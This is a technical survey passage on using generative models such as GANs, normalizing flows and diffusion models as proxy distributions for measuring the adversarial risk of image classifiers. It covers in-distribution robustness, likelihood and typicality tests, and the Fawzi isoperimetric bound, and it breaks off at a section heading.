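# Generative models as stand-ins for the data distribution when measuring adversarial risk

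## Adversarial risk and the need for a model of the data

Adversarial risk measures how often a small change to an input can cause a machine-learning classifier to make an error. Measuring it requires a probability distribution over inputs, but nobody can write down that distribution for photographs, speech or network traffic. Since 2018, several research groups have therefore trained generative models, which are neural networks that produce new examples resembling those in a dataset, and studied adversarial risk on their outputs. The distribution of those outputs serves as a proxy distribution for the unknown one. A theorem or measurement obtained this way holds for the proxy, and applies to real inputs only to the extent that the two distributions agree in the respects relevant to that result.

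### Classifiers and small perturbations

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one of $K$ labels. For an image, $x$ is a list of $m$ numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $m = 3{,}072$. With every value scaled to between 0 and 1, each image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube, which the classifier divides into ten regions.

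An adversarial perturbation is a small vector $\delta$ that moves $x$ across a boundary between regions, although a person would see no difference. According to NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, researchers demonstrated the effect on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found how to use gradients to construct such perturbations for neural networks.

"Small" needs a norm, a rule for measuring the length of $\delta$. Two are in common use:

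$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_m^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm measures straight-line distance, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single value. They can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight of its 256 brightness levels, gives an $\ell_\infty$ length of 0.031 but an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. Changing only one colour value of one pixel, from 0 to 1, gives a length of 1 in both norms.

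More than a decade of work has not removed the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined a standard network that labels 94.78% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly under every perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ length up to 8/255, was 0%. Such scores are generally upper bounds, because the attack programs used to measure them may miss a perturbation that causes a wrong label.

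### Risk over a distribution

Write $\mu$ for the distribution of inputs and $f^*$ for the true labelling. The risk of a classifier is its ordinary error rate, and its adversarial risk at distance $\epsilon$ is the probability that a random input has a misclassified input within that distance. In the notation of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*:

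$$\mathrm{Risk}_\mu(f) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[f(x) \neq f^*(x)\big],$$

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}^\epsilon_\mu(f) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\exists\, x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x') \neq f^*(x')\big].$$

The ball around $x$ is the set of all $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Since $x$ itself lies in the ball, adversarial risk is never below ordinary risk.

A test set gives a good estimate of ordinary risk. An error rate near 5%, measured on 10,000 independent images, has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Adversarial risk is harder to estimate because it depends on every point in the ball around each image. With 256 brightness levels and a radius of eight levels, the ball around one CIFAR-10 image can contain $17^{3072}$ images, roughly $10^{3780}$. Most of them are a photograph plus noise, and a dataset of tens of thousands of pictures provides almost no evidence about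 which ones a camera might produce.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, computed the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.220, against a usual perturbation size of 0.031. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 0.110 against 0.031, and for the handwritten digits of MNIST it was 0.812 against 0.1. So, apart from a few duplicated or noisy images, no ball of the usual size around a test image contains a training image with a different label. This supports the hope that a robust classifier exists, but the distances describe only the images in these collections, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying classes may be closer than any sampled pair.

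More data would not always help. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the inputs are strings of bits and the first two bits always agree. The true label could be the first bit or the second, and no sample, however large, can show which, because the two rules agree on every input that the distribution produces. They disagree when one of the two bits is flipped, so any classifier has adversarial risk of at least 1/2 under at least one of the rules. This problem comes entirely from perturbed inputs that could never have occurred, and it disappears if perturbed inputs are required to be possible under the distribution.

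In some fields that requirement comes from the application. Attacks on network traffic or program files have to follow the rules of the format, and NIST notes that methods carried over from images tend to produce infeasible examples there. For images, the requirement is expressed through the data manifold, the thin, lower-dimensional set on or near which real inputs are assumed to lie. Salvatore and colleagues estimate the dimension of a CIFAR-10 class at about 10 by one method and about 20 by another, out of 3,072, so nearly every direction of perturbation leads away from the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that misclassified inputs also exist on it. To show the latter, the researchers needed a description of the manifold, which they got from generative models trained on each class.

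### What a generator supplies

A generator is a function $g$ that turns a random latent vector $z$ into an input $x = g(z)$. The latent vector is a list of $d$ numbers, usually independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, here written $\nu$; the space of all such vectors is the latent space. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, but after training a move through the latent space often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a change of lighting or of an object's shape. The generator also fixes a distribution over inputs. The probability that $g(z)$ lands in a set $A$ is the Gaussian probability of all the latent vectors that $g$ sends into $A$:

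$$\mu(A) = \nu\big(\{z : g(z) \in A\}\big).$$

Training aims to bring this distribution close to the one behind the dataset. The model can then serve as a proxy, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts it. Three families of model matter here. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains the generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated examples from real ones. A normalizing flow builds the generator out of invertible steps, so that training can compute the probability density of each real example and raise it. A diffusion model gradually adds noise to real examples until only noise remains, and trains a network to reverse the process. Generation then starts from pure noise.

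A generator $g$ can supply as many fresh samples as a study of adversarial risk needs. Its range, the set of everything it can output, also settles which perturbed inputs are allowed, which the test set left open. A perturbed input is allowed if some latent vector produces it. This criterion is only as good as the generator. It allows a blend of two digits that no one would write if $g$ can output it, and it excludes a genuine photograph that lies outside the range.

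### Two distances to a change of prediction

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, turned this into a pair of definitions. For an input $x = g(z)$, the in-distribution robustness is the distance to the nearest change of prediction among the generator's outputs:

$$r_{\mathrm{in}}(x) = \min_{r} \|g(z+r) - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(g(z+r)) \neq f(x).$$

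The unconstrained robustness is the same distance over all possible inputs:

$$r_{\mathrm{unc}}(x) = \min_{r} \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) \neq f(x).$$

The formula for $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ searches over the latent space but minimises a distance between images. If $r$ is the latent step that achieves $r_{\mathrm{in}}$, then $g(z+r) - x$ is a perturbation of the image that changes the prediction. Since $r_{\mathrm{unc}}$ is the size of the smallest such perturbation, $r_{\mathrm{unc}}(x) \le r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$.

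Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the set-up with a generator small enough to draw. The latent variable is a single number, the "image" is a point in the plane, and

$$g(z) = (\cos 2\pi z,\ \sin 2\pi z).$$

Every output lies on a circle of radius 1. As $z$ goes from 0 to 1, the output goes once around the circle, and if $z$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, the outputs are spread almost evenly over it. A classifier also accepts inputs from the rest of the plane, which the generator never produces.

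Suppose a classifier gives one label to the right half of the plane and another to the left half, and take $x = g(0) = (1, 0)$. The nearest point on the decision boundary is the origin, so $r_{\mathrm{unc}} = 1$. An adversary confined to the circle must reach its top or bottom, at $z = \pm\tfrac14$, a straight-line distance of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ from $x$. Now suppose the classifier also returns the wrong label inside a disc of radius 0.01 around $(1.05, 0)$. Unconstrained robustness at $x$ falls to 0.04, but in-distribution robustness stays at 1.41, and the classifier still correctly labels every point the generator can produce.

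Real classifiers show both patterns. Fawzi and colleagues trained a GAN with $d = 100$ on SVHN and another on CIFAR-10, then searched for the closest point to each generated image at which a classifier's prediction changed. The table gives the distance within which the predicted label changed for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the typical length of an image vector.

| Dataset | Classifier | In-distribution | Unconstrained | Ratio |
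|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LeNet, two layers | 0.033 | 0.0039 | 8.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.0059 | 0.00020 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.0083 | 0.0020 | 4 |

Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images with their correct labels, made the CIFAR-10 network ten times as robust to unconstrained perturbations but only 1.4 times as robust within the GAN's range. It mostly fixed defects like the tiny disc. The ratios are rough because the networks and the GAN date from 2018 and the search may have missed shorter perturbations.

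Zhang and colleagues apply the same restriction to risk. They use a separate generator $g_i$ for each class $i$, and define the in-distribution adversarial risk as

$$\mathrm{In\text{-}AdvRisk}^\epsilon_\mu(f) = \Pr_{(x,i)\sim\mu}\big[\exists\, z' : \|g_i(z') - x\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(g_i(z')) \neq f^*(g_i(z'))\big].$$

With a single generator, the index $i$ drops out. Restricting the adversary cannot raise its probability of success, so in-distribution adversarial risk is at most adversarial risk. This inequality is the counterpart of $r_{\mathrm{unc}} \le r_{\mathrm{in}}$.

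### A changed prediction or a wrong one

The distance and risk formulas count different events. Both $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $r_{\mathrm{unc}}$ compare $f(x')$ with $f(x)$, so any change of prediction counts, even a correct one, whereas the risks compare $f(x')$ with the true label $f^*(x')$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call these the prediction-change and error-region definitions, and show that they can lead to very different conclusions about the same classifier.

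If the true label in the circle example is "right half" or "left half", the classifier without the defect is perfect. Under the true-label definition, its adversarial risk is 0 at every $\epsilon$ because no input is misclassified. Under the change-of-prediction definition, its robustness is the average distance from a point on the circle to the dividing line, which is $2/\pi \approx 0.64$. Its adversarial risk at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is then about 6.4%, the share of points close enough to the line for a perturbation to change the prediction.

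The disagreement can also go in the other direction. Suppose inputs are strings of random bits, and the correct answer is "yes" when five particular bits are all 1. A classifier answers "yes" only when those five bits and fifteen others are all 1, so it is wrong on only 3.1% of inputs. By the formula of Diochnos and colleagues, an adversary must flip 10 bits on average to change its prediction, which suggests that the classifier is robust. But to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong, the adversary only has to set the five relevant bits to 1, and on average 2.5 of them start as 0.

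A third definition, common in benchmarks and used for the robust accuracy quoted earlier, compares $f(x')$ with the label of the original input, $f^*(x)$. It also penalises perfect classifiers. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the label says whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so a perfect parity classifier has a risk of 1 by this definition and 0 by the true-label one. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that once perturbations can reach the whole input space, the best classifier is a constant function by the benchmark definition and the true labelling by the true-label definition.

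All three coincide when the classifier is right about $x$ and the true label is constant in the ball. The separations that Yang and colleagues measured make a constant label a fair assumption for standard image sets at the usual perturbation sizes. The assumption is much less safe at the larger distances that theorems about generators often involve.

Counting changes of prediction is the easier option. As Fawzi and colleagues remark, it requires no true labels, so it can be done on any generated image. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes the version that uses true labels as typically not measurable, because perturbed points come without labels. A generator trained for one class gets around this problem, if one trusts that everything it outputs belongs to that class.

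The choice also settles what a limit on robustness can mean. Intrinsic robustness is the highest robustness that any classifier in a stated class $\mathcal F$ can reach on a given distribution:

$$\mathrm{Rob}^\epsilon_\mu(\mathcal F) = 1 - \inf_{f\in\mathcal F} \mathrm{AdvRisk}^\epsilon_\mu(f).$$

If $\mathcal F$ contains the true labelling, this equals 1 and is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider only classifiers whose ordinary risk is at least some $\alpha > 0$. Fawzi and colleagues don't need this condition because they count changes in prediction, so their limits also apply to a perfect classifier.

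## What normalizing flows and GANs each supply

Flows and GANs both turn Gaussian noise into images, but a flow's latent space has as many dimensions as the image, while a GAN's usually has far fewer. A flow can therefore generate every possible image, while a GAN can usually generate only a small fraction of them. For a flow, the previous section's definitions of in-distribution robustness and risk rule out no images unless they include a test of plausibility, and researchers have struggled to find a good one.

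### Flows: an invertible map with a density

The generator of a normalizing flow is a bijection, so every input $x$ comes from exactly one latent vector, $z = g^{-1}(x)$. The latent vector must then have as many entries as the input, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Invertibility also gives the probability density at any input, through the change-of-variables formula:

$$p(x) = \phi\big(g^{-1}(x)\big)\,\big|\det J(x)\big|.$$

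Here $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $g^{-1}$ at $x$. The determinant, or volume term, measures how much $g^{-1}$ expands a small region around $x$. Where $g$ compresses latent space, the same probability occupies a smaller volume, so the density is higher.

A generator can give a higher density to an input that comes from a less likely latent value. In one dimension, let $z$ be standard Gaussian, with $g(z) = 2z$ for negative $z$ and $g(z) = z/10$ otherwise. The input $x = -2$ comes from $z = -1$, where the Gaussian density is 0.242. Since $g$ stretches that side by a factor of two, $p(-2) = 0.121$. The input $x = 0.2$ comes from $z = 2$, where the Gaussian density is only 0.054, but $g$ compresses that side by a factor of ten, so $p(0.2) = 0.54$. Half of all samples are negative, but the density of negative inputs never exceeds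 0.2.

For images, the difficulty is to build a flexible bijection whose determinant is cheap to compute. RealNVP and Glow, the two image flows that researchers have studied most in this connection, stack many coupling layers, which de Bruin (2024) describes in *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*. On the way from image to latent vector, each layer splits its input into two parts, copies $x_a$ unchanged, and replaces $x_b$ with

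$$y_b = x_b \odot \exp\big(s(x_a)\big) + t(x_a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and a neural network computes $s$ and $t$. To undo the step, one recomputes $s$ and $t$ from the copied part, subtracts $t$ and divides by $\exp(s)$. The logarithm of the layer's determinant is just the sum of the entries of $s$.

Training maximises the average $\log p(x)$ over the training images. Papers usually report the result in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/m$, so a lower number means a higher density. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in flows declined around 2021 to 2022 as diffusion models succeeded, and a team at Apple revived it in 2025 with TarFlow, a flow built from transformer blocks.

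### GANs and their hybrids

GAN training never computes a density. The discriminator $D(x)$ estimates the probability that $x$ is a real image, and the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_g \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(g(z))\big)\big].$$

The first average runs over real images and the second over latent vectors. Neither average requires inverting the generator, so the designer can choose a small latent space, such as the 100 dimensions in the GANs of Fawzi and colleagues. The outputs then form a set of at most 100 dimensions inside a 3,072-dimensional space, and this set has no volume. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that a distribution on such a set has no density in the usual sense. Most photographs also have no latent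 vector that produces them exactly, so one can only search for an output close to the photograph.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds an encoder, a network that proposes latent vectors for a given image, and trains it together with the generator to reconstruct the image. A second term in the training objective keeps the proposed vectors close to the Gaussian. VAE images tend to be blurry, so a VAE-GAN hybrid also trains a discriminator on them. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* used VAE-GANs to model each class. The encoder supplies a latent vector for a real image in one pass, but decoding that vector returns only an approximation of the image. VAEs and VAE-GANs are also open to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) cites work from 2018 that manipulated their reconstructions by perturbing the input images.

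### Diffusion models as flows

A diffusion model usually adds a little fresh noise at each step of generation, so the starting noise does not determine the image. A deterministic sampler adds none and follows a differential equation, $dx_t/dt = u_t(x_t)$, with the image at $t = 0$ and pure noise at $t = 1$. The trained denoising network supplies the velocity $u_t$. DDIM is the standard sampler of this type. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that the random and deterministic procedures produce the same distribution if the network is exact.

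Solving the equation in the other direction turns an image back into noise, which makes the model a flow with $d = m$. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) gives its density as

$$\log p(x_0) = \log \phi(x_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot u_t(x_t)\, dt,$$

where the integral takes the place of the volume term. In practice the value contains errors from the network, from the finite step size and from the estimate of the divergence $\nabla\!\cdot u_t$. Latent diffusion models are an exception to $d = m$. They run this process on the compressed codes of an autoencoder, so the decoder limits what they can output, much as in a GAN.

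### What each range excludes

Suppose $g$ is a flow onto the whole input space, and take any input $x'$ whatever. The latent step $r = g^{-1}(x') - z$ gives $g(z+r) = x'$, so the definition of in-distribution robustness allows $x'$. The search then runs over exactly the same inputs as the unconstrained one, and

$$r_{\mathrm{in}}(x) = r_{\mathrm{unc}}(x).$$

In the circle example, a flow trained on points of the circle would put nearly all its samples near the circle, but every point of the plane would still have a latent vector. The small defect at $(1.05, 0)$ would therefore count, so $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ would be 0.04 instead of 1.41. In-distribution adversarial risk has the same problem, and training a separate flow for each class makes it worse. Each of the ten generators can output every image, so if an image belongs to a class whenever that class's generator can output it, every image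 belongs to all ten classes.

A GAN's range does exclude inputs, but the minimum still runs over all latent vectors, including ones that the model would practically never draw. The squared length of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian vector is a sum of $d$ independent squares, with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. The length therefore stays close to $\sqrt d$, and most draws lie in a shell whose width hardly depends on $d$, as *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) works out. For $d = 100$, about 95% of draws have a length between 8.6 and 11.4. The chance of a length above 20 is less than $10^{-35}$, yet the minimum in the definition of $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ includes such vectors. It also includes $z = 0$, where the Gaussian density is highest, although almost no samples fall near the centre because it has so little volume. Including these vectors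 can only shorten the distance found.

The shell is an instance of a typical set, the region where $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average $H$, called the entropy. For a standard Gaussian, this condition amounts to a length near $\sqrt d$. With a flow, one can restrict the perturbed inputs in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{density:}\quad & \log p(x') \ge \tau,\\
\text{latent norm:}\quad & \big|\,\|g^{-1}(x')\| - \sqrt d\,\big| \le \kappa,\\
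\text{typicality:}\quad & \big|-\log p(x') - H\,\big| \le \kappa.
\end{aligned}$$

The resulting robustness depends on the cut-off. As the restriction loosens, the distance falls towards $r_{\mathrm{unc}}$, so a figure without its threshold means little.

The restrictions can also keep different inputs. In the one-dimensional example, requiring a density of at least 0.3 keeps $x = 0.2$ and rejects all negative inputs, which make up half the distribution. Requiring $|z| \le 1.5$ rejects $x = 0.2$ and keeps $x = -2$. More generally, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that an invertible change of coordinates can make any strictly positive density on a convex region uniform. Neither density nor typicality then singles out any point, even though the new coordinates describe the same objects. The inputs that a density threshold keeps therefore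 depend partly on the choice of coordinates, and pixel values are only one way to describe images.

### Density as a test of plausibility

Even in pixel coordinates, density is a poor guide to which images resemble the training set. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and scored images it had not seen. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN house numbers averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, that gap corresponds to a density about $10^{994}$ times higher for a typical house number than for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Images of a single constant colour had an even higher density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that generates images pixel by pixel, also ranked SVHN above CIFAR-10. However, a Glow trained on SVHN assigned SVHN images the higher density.

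The volume term was the first suspect, since it was larger for SVHN while the latent density was slightly lower. But a version of Glow with the same volume term for every image produced the same ranking. For that version, Nalisnick and colleagues expanded $\log p$ to second order around the shared mean image $x_0$ of the two datasets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\mathrm{SVHN}} - \Sigma_{\mathrm{CIFAR}})\big\}.$$

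The matrices $\Sigma$ hold the pixel variances and covariances. House numbers vary less from image to image, and the log-density curves downwards, so the right-hand side is positive. The formula also predicts that fading an image towards mid-grey raises its density, which happened for both datasets.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the coupling layers. A large $s$ raises the volume term, but it also inflates the latent vector unless $t$ nearly cancels the pixels it is added to. Training therefore favours layers that predict one half of the pixels from the other. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow trained on photographs of clothing also predicts the missing pixels of a handwritten digit very well. The researchers found that the architecture can separate two datasets when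 trained explicitly to do so, but that ordinary training doesn't lead it to.

These two accounts are compatible, and both imply that a density threshold favours smooth, low-contrast images. When used to measure adversarial risk, such a threshold would more readily admit perturbations that blur or fade a picture than ones that add detail, regardless of which a camera might produce.

### Typicality and latent-norm tests

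A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images of house numbers like those in SVHN, though it assigns them high density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, inferred that such images lie outside the model's typical set, as the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian does. Their test averages $-\log p$ over a batch of images and flags the batch if the average is unusually far above or below that of the training set. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, even with 150 images per batch. A Glow trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same distribution of densities as faces, so the test could not detect them. A study of adversarial risk has to judge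 perturbed images one at a time, and this kind of test is weakest on single images.

Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, did test single images, including adversarial examples. They scored each CIFAR-10 image by the distance of its latent norm from $\sqrt d \approx 55.4$, then measured the chance that an abnormal image scores higher than a normal one, which is 50% for guessing. This chance was 99% for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/256 and 75% for 2/256. It was 51% for the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a short $\ell_2$ perturbation. There, the lengths of two parts of the latent vector had shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out. A norm also discards direction, so the test would pass a vector with 55.4 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere, which looks like no Gaussian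 draw.

Osada and colleagues had more success using numerical error. In practice, converting an image to its latent vector and back returns a slightly different image, and the difference tends to be larger away from the data manifold. Scoring images by this difference raised the figure for the Carlini–Wagner attack to 96%. However, the attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and the study did not cover adversarial examples on the manifold, which are the inputs that in-distribution robustness concerns.

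Latent norms are no more reliable in newer models. *NoiseTilt* (2026) reports that latent vectors of length exactly $\sqrt d$ can behave very differently in a pretrained diffusion model. *Time-reversed Flow Matching with Worst Transport in High-dimensional Latent Space* (2025) found that a related type of model mapped real images back to noise vectors shorter than $\sqrt d$. A threshold taken from the Gaussian formula could therefore reject real data, so setting the threshold from the norms of held-out real images is safer.

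### Small perturbations that change the likelihood

An adversary limited to small perturbations cannot turn a picture of a frog into a picture of a house number, so comparisons between datasets are only indirect evidence about a threshold. Pope and colleagues tested small perturbations directly, using gradients to find the change within a given $\ell_\infty$ distance that most reduced an image's density under Glow. The table gives average bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, with perturbation sizes in brightness levels. Hybrid training means training on equal numbers of original and perturbed images.

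| Largest change | Standard training | Hybrid training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 |

A change of a single brightness level, which nobody would notice, nearly doubled the score. Pope and colleagues also attacked in the other direction, perturbing an image of random noise until its score was 4.2, close to that of a real photograph. A density threshold on the standard model would therefore wrongly reject images that look untouched and wrongly accept noise.

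A Gaussian model of the data explains part of this sensitivity. If the data vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ in some direction, moving a distance $\epsilon$ from the mean in that direction lowers $\log p$ by $\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2$. Data near a thin manifold have tiny $\sigma$ in many directions, so the drop can be very large. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that likelihoods in a high-dimensional space are unavoidably numerically unstable when the data have low intrinsic dimension. Hybrid training flattens the density enough to resist the attack with little loss of performance on clean images. But Pope and colleagues attacked only the density, whereas an adversary facing a density threshold has to change the classifier's prediction while keeping the density high.

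### Likelihoods since 2024

Work on newer models has clarified the problem but not removed it. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes it to the model's distribution having few dimensions around simple images, which makes the density there high but the total probability small. The paper adds a second threshold, on an estimate of this local dimension, and using both clearly outperformed using density alone. *Resultant* (2024) cites research that rejects typical sets as the explanation and attributes the problem to errors in the estimated density.

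The typical-set picture is also harder to apply to natural images. For a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, $-\log_2 p$ varies between samples by only about 0.02 bits per dimension, so a narrow band contains nearly all samples. But *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) cites a finding by Guth and colleagues that the log probabilities of natural images spread widely and depend on content. A band wide enough for both plain and detailed photographs will exclude much less than a narrow one.

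Different models also assign high probability to different kinds of images. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), which trained a model on 64 × 64 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the most probable samples are single objects on plain backgrounds and the least probable are densely textured. In *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026), which also used ImageNet at that size, sharper images had the highest densities, while blurrier images and regular geometric patterns had the lowest. Two studies using the same threshold rule could therefore allow different perturbations if they used different models.

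The best recent results come from modeling features instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) computed diffusion likelihoods on image features from a pretrained network and matched leading methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument that the choice of coordinates matters. The approach is less promising as a limit on an adversary, because small perturbations can mislead the network that extracts the features.

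## Smooth generators and the limit on every classifier's robustness

A generator is smooth if a short step in latent space changes the image only slightly. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, many of such a generator's outputs are close to a change of prediction, and they gave a formula for how many. The formula applies to classifiers of any accuracy and depends only on the generator's smoothness and how often the classifier predicts each class. For the GANs they trained in 2018, the formula gave distances to a change of prediction that were far larger than the perturbations attacks find in practice. The theorem also led them to a dilemma about human vision, since a person sorting images into categories is a classifier too.

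### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs a modulus of continuity for the generator, which is an increasing function $\omega$ such that

$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le \omega\big(\|z - z'\|_2\big) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

In the simplest case, $\omega(t) = Lt$, where $L$ is the generator's Lipschitz constant, so a latent step of length 1 moves the image by at most $L$. The definition also allows $\omega(0) > 0$, which covers a generator that jumps between separate groups of images.

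A classifier labels every generated image, so it also labels every latent vector, through $f(g(z))$. This divides the latent space into $K$ regions, which can have any shape. In the main step of the proof, Fawzi and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that much of the latent space must lie near a border between regions.

The oldest isoperimetric inequality is about areas in the plane. Among shapes of a given area, a disc has the shortest perimeter, so it gains the least area when one adds a thin border around it. As *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, half-spaces take the place of discs when one measures sets by Gaussian probability. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, and let $A_t$ be the set of points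 within distance $t$ of a set $A$. Then

$$\nu(A) = \Phi(a) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \nu(A_t) \ge \Phi(a + t).$$

If $A$ has probability 1/2, then $a = 0$, and at least $\Phi(1) \approx 84\%$ of all latent vectors lie in $A$ or within distance 1 of it. This bound holds in any dimension. In 100 dimensions, a typical latent vector has length about 10, so a distance of 1 is short by comparison.

Now take one class $i$, which the classifier predicts with probability $p_i$, and let $A$ be the part of latent space where it predicts anything else. Then $a_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$. By the inequality, the points within $t$ of $A$ have probability at least $\Phi(a_i + t)$. Subtracting $A$ itself leaves a probability of at least $\Phi(a_i + t) - \Phi(a_i)$ for latent vectors that the classifier assigns to class $i$ but that lie within $t$ of a different prediction. A latent step of length $t$ moves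 the image by at most $\omega(t)$, so setting $t = \omega^{-1}(\eta)$ keeps the image within $\eta$ of where it started. Adding up the classes gives the theorem:

$$\Pr\big[r_{\mathrm{in}}(x) \le \eta\big] \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big(\Phi\big(a_i + \omega^{-1}(\eta)\big) - \Phi(a_i)\Big).$$

For a generator with Lipschitz constant $L$, $\omega^{-1}(\eta) = \eta/L$, which is 1 when $\eta = L$. With two equally likely classes, $a_i = 0$ and the sum is $2 \times (0.841 - 0.5) = 0.68$, so at least 68% of generated images lie within $L$ of another generated image that the classifier labels differently. With ten equally likely classes, $a_i = 1.28$ and the sum is $10 \times (0.989 - 0.9) = 0.89$, so at least 89% do. The table gives the same calculation for more classes, along with the largest median distance that the theorem permits.

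| Equally likely classes | Share within $L$ of a change | Median distance, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 0.67 $L$ |
| 10 | 89% | 0.36 $L$ |
| 100 | 96% | 0.25 $L$ |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.20 $L$ |

The guaranteed shares are lower when one class dominates. If a two-class classifier gives the same answer 99% of the time, the guaranteed share within $L$ is only 9%, and if it always gives the same answer, the share is zero. When no class has a probability above 1/2, Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler bound, $1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\exp(-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2)$. This bound is convenient at larger distances, guaranteeing 83% at $\eta = 2L$, but it guarantees only 24% at $\eta = L$, where the full sum is a better choice.

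The argument extends to pairs of classifiers. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of generated images, and no class has a probability above $1/2 - \delta$. Then for all but a share $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\exp(-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2) + 2\delta$ of images, a single perturbation of length at most $\eta$ changes both predictions. If the classifiers disagree on 5% of images, this holds for at least 73% of images at $\eta = 2L$. Fawzi and colleagues offer this as an explanation for transferability, the common finding that a perturbation made for one network also fools another.

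### Which classifiers reach the limit

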